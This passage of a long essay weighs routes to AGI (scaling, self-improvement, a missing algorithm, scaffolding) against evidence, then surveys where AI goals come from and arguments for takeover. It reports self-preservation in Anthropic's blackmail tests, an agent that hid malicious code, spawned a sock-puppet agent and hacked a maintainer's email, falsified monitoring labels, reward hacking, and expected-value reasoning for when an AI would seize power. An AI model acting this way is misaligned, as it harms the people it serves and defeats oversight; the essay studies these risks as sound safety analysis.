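| Scaffolding | 90% | 26% | 40% | 19% |

Rising capability does very little to separate the four routes. Evidence that the gains mostly require more compute would support the scaling route, but it would barely weaken the missing-algorithm route, because people like Byrnes already believe that language models depend on data and compute. We also can't learn much about an undiscovered algorithm by studying language models.

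Even a surprising result may reveal little, as a bet between Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky shows. Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has argued with Yudkowsky for years about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. They looked for a near-term forecast they disagreed on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had reached the gold standard, and Christiano later conceded.

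An observer who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour (92 to 84). Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, this implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if a fast takeoff was coming and 6% likely otherwise.

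But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that no system could solve the sixth. Yudkowsky earned credit as a forecaster, but the result gives little evidence for any one route over the others.

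### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

A better test is to ask how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

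N_eff = N·e^(g·t) and D_eff = D·e^(h·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h when N and D stay fixed. According to the fitted formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

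Over nine years this compounds to a 22,000-fold saving. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

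The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues doubted this assumption themselves and noted that they had never directly observed a saving as large as 22,000-fold.

#### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes from the older LSTM network to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold saving, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes added, the total stayed below 100-fold.

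They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed for a typical large training run of 2023 by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction, which rebalanced model size and training text, cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold reduction that the researchers could explain.

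This means that measured "algorithmic progress" depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer and then invented nothing else. Their compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, and at that pace the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by roughly 63% a year. Algorithms would therefore seem to be improving exponentially relative to an LSTM, even though they wouldn't have improved at all since the first transformer.

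The argument is weakest in its extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the argument extends results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out data quality, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the progress. If methods had improved tenfold a year in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but the two networks don't look different enough to account for that. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

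Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much the savings from better algorithms depend on scale. They counted the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a network for each token, as a constant twofold saving. Later work estimated that the saving grows with compute, with estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale.

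On the other side, Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against this view for pretraining up to 2023, but they don't cover the reinforcement learning that came later.

#### The frontier and the followers

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69% correct.

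Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. That share may overstate the role of scaling. The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 2, which took far less compute than GPT-4. The best late model was GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI has never published. The compute estimates also leave out most of the compute that developers now use for reinforcement learning.

Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Scaling therefore describes the leaders' progress better than it describes how others catch up. But catching up also depends partly on scale, since small models often learn from the outputs of large ones.

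*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, looked only at how quickly later models match a level of capability already reached. Its most intuitive analysis found that the compute needed to do so fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent successor would look like a great advance by comparison.

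#### Byrnes's reading of the same history

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes agrees with Gundlach and colleagues and goes further. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He attributes the rest of the progress to better data, methods for handling long texts, new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning, and engineering that gets more out of each chip. He thinks some larger estimates count compute twice. When a company adds chips, communication between them slows the whole cluster, and engineers work to restore its efficiency. Those estimates count the extra chips as more compute and the engineers' work as a better algorithm, even though that work only recovers the efficiency lost by adding the chips.

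Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold fall. He suggests this could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account is possible, so they aren't independent evidence for it. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that reinforcement learning should also count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it.

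These estimates of yearly savings differ mainly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Compute saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer | About 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, compared with an LSTM, to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining methods and data, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
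| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers (7.5-fold in about 20 months) | About 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including data and later stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

#### What the studies imply for each route

The evidence supports the scaling route most, though algorithms also mattered. Without the transformer, the most important algorithm of the period, developers would have needed about 352 times more compute to reach the same loss in 2023. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would have delayed them by a little over four years.

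The history gives the missing-algorithm route some support, because it shows that one rare discovery can matter more than hundreds of refinements. But the transformer's advantage was modest on small hardware. A new algorithm of the same kind would have a large advantage only in large data centres, which isn't what Byrnes expects.

Byrnes, by contrast, thinks researchers quickly get close to the best that a method can do with the available data and hardware, so a new paradigm wouldn't need thousands of person-years of refinement. He calls this weak evidence. It also omits that after researchers had a nearly optimal transformer, they still needed enormous increases in compute to reach today's systems. Byrnes expects the next paradigm not to need such increases, but this is an assumption that the history of language models doesn't support.

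The argument for recursive self-improvement depends on how fast methods improve when the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought estimated this from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Gains doubled about every 7 months when measured along the historical growth in compute, but only about every 13 months for training runs held at 10^18 operations, and even those slower gains came mostly from the switch to transformers. This suggests that an intelligence explosion on existing chips would be harder than older estimates implied. Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If larger experiments reveal better algorithms, AI researchers with today's huge data centres might find many that smaller experiments could not reveal.

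None of these studies isolates the effect of scaffolds, so they leave that route untested.

### Old forecasts against the record

Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson between 2008 and 2013, before language models mattered, and Christiano in 2021, soon after GPT-3. These debates are useful because the forecasters couldn't fit their views to what happened next. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the earlier debate using evidence up to 2023, judged that Hanson had done a little better overall.

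#### Small group or large industry

Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated AI from superhuman ability, and that a small team could find them. He estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as intelligent as a person's. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements from a large community. He wrote that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

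The record so far clearly favours Hanson. The leading systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on compute. Hanson also expected designs to converge, so that an improvement in one project would help the others, while Yudkowsky expected an improvement to help only the project that made it. Nearly every leading language model is now a transformer, and improvements to transformers also help with speech and images.

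Hanson was wrong about some things too. He thought Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a promising approach, and he expected AI to learn to use it before learning from ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky correctly dismissed Cyc.

Yudkowsky later said that AI progress had relied on huge amounts of compute because researchers weren't clever enough to do without it. On this view, his forecast hasn't really been tested yet, because someone may still find an efficient program. That is possible, and Byrnes believes something similar. But someone who relied on Yudkowsky's forecast in 2008 would have been looking for a breakthrough from a small project with little compute while the industry was building data centres.

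#### A jump or a steady climb

Christiano's best-known forecast is that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He reasons that before an extremely powerful AI exists, there will be a slightly weaker one that already transforms the world.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this forecast in 2021. Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. His examples were the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it became so, and chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery of humans but nothing close to a tenth of their impact. He also thought that regulation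 would stop moderately capable AI from transforming the economy, and that an AI able to hide only 95% of its plans would wait, while one that could hide all of them might act.

Ordinary economic growth today is very weak evidence for either forecast over the other, because both Christiano and Yudkowsky expected some growth before AI became powerful enough to matter. Christiano's forecast would fail if output doubled in one year without the slower doubling first, and Yudkowsky's would fail if the slower doubling came first, but neither has happened.

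Benchmarks provide earlier evidence, though only about capability. The record on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, or about 1.25 points a month. No new record beat the previous one by more than 2.8 points. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, so the rise has continued at almost the same pace.

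AI progress hasn't been perfectly steady. Progress on most of Epoch AI's measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Claude Mythos, a later model, made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index but was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. He suggested four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with long tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He favoured the first two. METR's later assessment found a faster pace at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI, but we can't infer from one company's trend what happens near superintelligence.

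Steady progress is still mild evidence for Christiano's view, because he predicted it and Yudkowsky only allowed for it. It is weaker evidence for any one of the routes over the others, because scaling, gradual self-improvement and better scaffolds can all produce it.

#### Even or uneven abilities

Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could match people at something like biology research without a general mind that could also learn many other jobs. Hanson expected AI to gain abilities by accumulating a great deal of specialised knowledge. Language models partly support both views, because one network can do many kinds of work but does some much better than others.

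The newest models show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", so he can argue that the deeply general system he had in mind hasn't arrived. He has also claimed that he predicted simple networks would generalise widely, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear version of that prediction in the original debate.

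We can't tell which route is right from unevenness alone. If it shrinks as developers add compute and varied training, the scaling route is more likely to be right. If models keep failing at jobs that people learn by doing, even after much more training, Byrnes's view is more likely to be right. Specialist agents that cover one another's weaknesses would be evidence for scaffolding.

#### How much data learning needs

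Hanson thought an AI would need much of the knowledge that civilisation has accumulated. Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could do without most of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as strong support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow systems that learned quickly without human knowledge. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, started from human games.

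General systems have relied on human writing far more than Yudkowsky expected. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than the roughly 100 million words a child hears by age twelve. Reinforcement learning has since reduced this dependence, but mainly for problems with checkable answers.

This record supports Hanson's account of what people would build. It doesn't show that learning requires so much data, because children learn from far less. Children, however, start with an evolved brain and learn from sight, touch and other people. No artificial system has yet learned broad skills from as little experience as a child has, so the forecast that one will do so and then improve rapidly remains untested.

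### What researchers thought in 2025

In early 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Respondents to this survey could have meant several things, although many people cite it as evidence for a missing algorithm. Some may have thought language models needed memory and better tools, while others may have expected a completely different kind of AI. The survey also came before the Olympiad gold medals and the mathematical proofs of 2026. Those results don't refute the majority's view, since a system can prove famous theorems and still be unable to run a company. Genewein and colleagues described a consensus in 2026 that the present recipe needs additions, but this was their impression of the field, not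 a newer poll.

There is also some reason to discount academic scepticism about dates. When discussing the Olympiad bet, Christiano guessed that most AI academics would share his low estimate and that people in deep learning would give higher ones. The higher estimates were more accurate. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one forecast and a guess about who would have made it.

### Which routes gained and which lost

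Scaling has gained the most support, because developers built today's systems largely by using much more compute on an architecture from 2017. The evidence favors a version of scaling that includes reinforcement learning and better data. The claim that predicting text is enough has lost support, since developers no longer rely on text prediction alone.

Recursive self-improvement has become a more plausible explanation of faster progress now that AI does a substantial part of the work at one leading company. Its stronger claim, that software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, has hardly been tested. Evidence that many improvements need larger training runs counts modestly against that claim.

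The missing-algorithm route's most testable prediction, that language models would soon stall, has failed, and small teams haven't overtaken the large companies. But its central claim is about a system that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence so far could not have refuted it. There is less reason than in 2020 to expect AGI to arrive first by this route, but almost as much reason to worry about what would happen if someone found the algorithm.

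Scaffolding is the hardest of the four routes to evaluate. Agents have become far more useful, but the underlying models improved at the same time, and the few comparisons that held the model fixed were too small to show what the scaffold contributed.

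## Where an AI system's goals come from under each route

A forecast of how AGI will arrive leaves open what the system will try to do. The best-known argument that it will try to take control from people is older than language models. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, laid it out step by step to look for gaps. With one of the steps split in two, it has four premises:

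| Premise | How far it depends on the route |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will pursue goals | A lot. A planning algorithm searches for actions that bring about a chosen result, while a text predictor needn't |
| Its goals will differ from ours | A lot. The goals come from different sources on each route |
| Most goals give it a reason to gain power | Little. This is a claim about goals in general, wherever they come from |
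| It will be able to win | Partly. If AGI arrives suddenly, people have less time to prepare defences |

If all four are true, the likely result is an AI takeover. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and one person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

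### Goals, power and the ability to win

In the classical picture, an advanced AI is a utility maximiser that always finds the best plan. Grace objects that no physical system can do the computation this requires. Real systems fall somewhere between a simple thermostat and a maximiser. A smarter thermostat might also control the windows, but only something close to a maximiser would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Companies want AI that pursues goals because it saves them from planning every step. They have less reason to want a maximiser, since a system that will do anything to achieve its goal is dangerous to an owner who can't describe exactly what they want.

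An AI could instead act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. Grace imagines systems that make plans and forecast the market but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because nothing in the behaviour they learned would lead them to consider it.

The premise that AI's goals will differ from ours usually relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) separates two versions of the thesis. The weaker is that an intelligent system won't automatically be good. The stronger treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. A random draw is a poor model of how a system that learned from human writing gets its goals. Grace adds that AI's goals need not match ours perfectly,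 because people's goals also differ. The risk depends on whether developers can get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

Instrumental convergence, the tendency of power and survival to help with almost any goal, is the hardest of the premises to deny. But an AI can have a reason to gain power without having enough reason to seize it. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it leaves people in charge and a 99% chance if it controls everything, and that people will shut it down if a takeover fails. A takeover attempt makes sense only if it has more than about a 91% chance of success (0.9/0.99). If people oppose the AI's goal, so that leaving them in charge gives it only a 10% chance, an attempt makes sense whenever success is more than about 10% likely.

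The AI's patience also matters. If the takeover would take ten years, and the AI values a result 20% less for each year it has to wait, then even a guaranteed takeover is worth only about 0.11 to it, compared with 0.9 for cooperating today. Grace gives the example of a player in a timed chess game, who has no reason to spend the time acquiring resources. In 2024, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence. AI Frontiers reports that he found "grains of truth" in it but thought people had vastly overstated the case for catastrophe as the default outcome.

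An AI might not need exotic technology to overthrow a government. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against one another, and leave the public unsure whether the AI, a company or the government had caused a crisis. An AI built by any route could try this. His timeline depends more on one route. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, in a scenario that involves an intelligence explosion.

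### Six sources of goals

#### An objective written by designers

In the classical examples, a person writes down the AI's objective. In one version of Bostrom's thought experiment, designers tell a powerful AI to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking. This happens because the designers left something out of the objective, which the AI follows as written.

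Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, in that leaving just one out of an AI's objective could ruin the future. If someone forgot to include boredom, for example, the same perfect moment might repeat forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but an image generator that has learned from photographs almost never does. Omissions are therefore most dangerous on routes where people have to write the objective by hand, such as a new planning algorithm that needs an explicit measure of success.

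Developers also write objectives in ordinary language in a language model's instructions. In one of Anthropic's tests, the instructions gave an AI the goal of serving American interests. The AI then read emails revealing that an employee was about to wipe it and was having an affair. The typical reasoning of models that chose blackmail, quoted in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), looks like a textbook example of instrumental convergence: being decommissioned would end their ability to serve American interests, so they had to prevent it.

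#### Imitation of human text

Kutasov and colleagues think imitation explains the blackmail better. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

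Two experiments support this. In a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, it misbehaved significantly less in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

On the scaling route, misalignment can arise because a model imitates the wrong character. The two explanations of the blackmail are compatible, since fictional AIs fight for survival partly because writers understood why a machine with a goal would. The explanations suggest different remedies, though. Better stories might be enough to correct a model that is playing a part, but not one that has worked out for itself why survival is useful.

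#### Reinforcement learning on scores

Training on scores can go wrong in two ways. The first is reward hacking, in which the score is faulty and the system earns it in a way the designers didn't intend. An agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. More recently, Google accidentally applied a penalty that taught a model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

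In goal misgeneralisation, the score is correct but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the same score during training. Suppose an agent practises on game levels where a coin always lies at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn identical scores, so training doesn't favour either goal. If someone then moves the coin, an agent that learned to go right will run past it.

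Good behaviour during training is consistent with more than one set of goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in language models by giving two models different documents about how a model should behave, then training both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models ended up with different values.

The gap between training and use can also be far wider than in most tests. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares a typical test to showing a fork-recognition program a new fork of a familiar design. Training a chatbot and hoping it will generalise to running the world is more like showing the program a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table.

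*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton consider training from human feedback a temporary fix, because it rewards AI for getting a high score and not for helping people. This was the main point of Christiano's warning in Toronto, and his example came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent trying to complete a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

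We would expect this behavior if training had taught a system to value finishing the task over honesty. But one incident can't show which part of the training was responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework meant to help by measuring how strongly different training pressures make a trait more common.

#### A reward system like the brain's

Byrnes expects AGI to learn throughout its life from a built-in reward function, as he thinks people do. Its goals would then depend on which situations the function rewards and what the AI learns about how to produce them. He warns that this kind of learning can turn a harmless-sounding aim into an extreme one. For example, an AI rewarded when a person is happy may conclude that it should drug them, and an AI penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

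Most people don't end up like this, which Byrnes attributes to the social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He has spent years trying to work out how those instincts work, and doesn't think anyone yet knows how to write a reward function that has the same effect. This source of goals belongs almost entirely to the missing-algorithm route. No brain-like AGI exists, so the drugging example is a prediction based on how simpler reward-driven systems behave.

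#### Inheritance from an AI predecessor

AI systems already help decide what later AI systems will value. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude wrote practice scenarios, answered them, and rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how Claude should act and why. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for some of this work because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

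Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples with a preference model, the AI that grades answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. This worked worse than instructing a language model to reject examples of misbehaviour. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these situations. When a grader misjudges some kinds of behaviour, every model trained on its grades can learn the same errors.

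People caught that flaw because they were still running the experiment. If AI systems take over the whole process, they may also produce the evidence that people would use to find mistakes. One of Anthropic's published case studies of misbehaviour by models from several developers involves falsified labels for monitoring AI. Training the next monitor on such labels would teach it to overlook the problem.

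Even a small chance of error adds up over many generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, and no one corrected the failures, all ten of the first ten generations would succeed only about 60% of the time. In practice, the errors might not be independent, and later systems might be better at correcting them.

#### The joint behaviour of many agents

A network of agents can push towards a result that none of its members has as a goal. For example, ten shipping companies might each have an AI that faithfully tries to keep its owner in business. If one company saves money by cutting its safety checks, the other nine AIs have a reason to recommend the same. The whole industry becomes less safe, even though every AI has done what its owner asked.

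AI Frontiers applies this reasoning to AI and humanity as a whole. People are fairly well aligned, yet competition over scarce resources still leads them into crime and war. AIs with broadly human values might compete with people for the same reason, and whether each side cooperated or fought would depend on what it expected the other to do. This danger matters most on the scaffolding route, but it could also arise on other routes because any cheap AGI would soon exist in large numbers.

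Agents can also mislead people by appearing to be independent. In the GitHub case, the supposed user who vouched for the code was part of the same scheme, so the two sources the maintainer saw were not independent.

### Byrnes on imitation and ruthlessness

Many people find today's models reassuring. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Liron Shapira told Byrnes that he used to think even an AI asked to make a cup of coffee would want to optimise the universe. Using Anthropic's coding agent changed his mind about this, because the agent works for a while, then stops and waits for the next request.

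Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that current models are mostly mild but thinks this is little evidence about superintelligence. He begins by asking how an AI that can build up innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, finds the right actions, since it can't be choosing them at random. He thinks only two answers work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does it. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has goals and searches for actions that achieve them.

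Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their ability from imitation, and since the people they imitate aren't ruthless, the models aren't either. Consequentialist algorithms find whatever earns the most reward, by any means available. He says that people who built such systems in the 2010s found them ruthless by default whenever they worked at all.

He then argues that imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge, so superintelligence must come from consequentialism. Somebody will either invent a new paradigm, which he expects, or modify language models to use consequentialism fully. Either route would produce a ruthless AI unless researchers first find a way to prevent it.

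Byrnes defends the step about imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry with no outside help. For the models to do the same, some mechanism in the box has to select which new ideas to keep. He argues that it has to select them by their results, or mistakes will pile up. Over the centuries, this mechanism would replace more and more of what the models had learned from people.

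#### The reply that models already combine both

One commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of how language models learn, so an optimist could expect AI that pursues results but keeps human-like goals because it began by imitating humans. The commenter imagined filling the box with competent adults who know how to write but can't remember anything for more than an hour. If they took obsessive notes and steadily improved how they used them, they might still invent a great deal. They would judge ideas by results without being ruthless, because they would still have human social instincts. If language models have picked up something like those instincts, they might keep them too.

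Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new field of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to an unfamiliar subject. The commenter wasn't very optimistic either, and expected developers to accidentally make such systems ruthless unless they were very skilled or extremely lucky.

The mathematical proofs of late 2026 make Byrnes's position harder to defend. If finding those proofs took more than imitation, models already use a good deal of consequentialism, yet most of them still stop when they finish the job. Byrnes can correctly reply that proving one theorem is far from building a civilisation in a box, but this turns his either/or into a question of degree. The question is then how much reward-based training a model can undergo before it loses its human-like restraint. The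 case of the agent that hacked a maintainer's email suggests that this restraint is already unreliable.

### Turner's case against the standard arguments

Alex Turner once proved theorems about when AI systems seek power, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he now calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He mainly disputes the claim that pretraining and a little human feedback will eventually produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well only until it can safely pursue its own goals.

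In Carlsmith's version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than possible honest models. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well in training, because it has a reason to pretend. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well.

Turner takes his reply from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who show that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers between 0 and 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all functions that give the right answers on the training examples give arbitrary answers to everything else. A function chosen at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries. Real networks do learn to solve new addition problems, because training doesn't select functions at random.

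Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that one should count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them. I think this defeats the counting argument but doesn't disprove its conclusion, and Turner himself says he hasn't shown that scheming is impossible.

Turner's other main objection is to Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning tends to create a system that seeks to maximise its reward signal. In simplified form, the learning rule is:

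change in weights = learning rate × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely)

Reward is a multiplier in this rule that determines how strongly training reinforces an action. The rule does not require the network to want reward or even to represent it. The boat went in circles because training had reinforced going in circles. An AI deciding to take control of its own reward would be a different process, so Turner thinks the boat is poor evidence that future AI will do so.

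But training reinforces anything that scores well, which could include a habit of working out what the grader will reward. Turner has shown that reward-seeking isn't automatic, but not how often it will happen.

From the start, Turner also excluded from his claim systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. When a commenter asked about training AI for an extremely long time on real outcomes, until it pursued them in all sorts of situations, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. Since 2024, developers have moved some way in that direction. AI Frontiers compares training reasoning models to training AlphaZero, and warns that human-like goals may drift as models optimise for answers a program can check. Turner's criticism therefore still applies to the argument he attacked, but it is less reassuring about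 the systems companies now build.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues asked whether training a model to behave well in one kind of situation improves its behaviour in others. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They mainly measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three fictional scenarios designed to elicit such behaviour.

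| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those explained examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
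| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | Not stated | 19% |

In the advice conversations, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, while in the tests the AI has the dilemma and can act. Training on this advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and it did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour. Teaching a model why an action is right seems to carry over better than showing it the right action, although nearly all the benefit disappeared when the explanations weren't good enough.

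In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it didn't test what happens when training rewards results regardless of how the model gets them. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if its training encouraged that.

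OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. On more realistic tests, whether the documents had described good or bad AI made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly conflict. But they suggest that whether the effects of training on such documents last may depend on the kind of reinforcement learning that follows.

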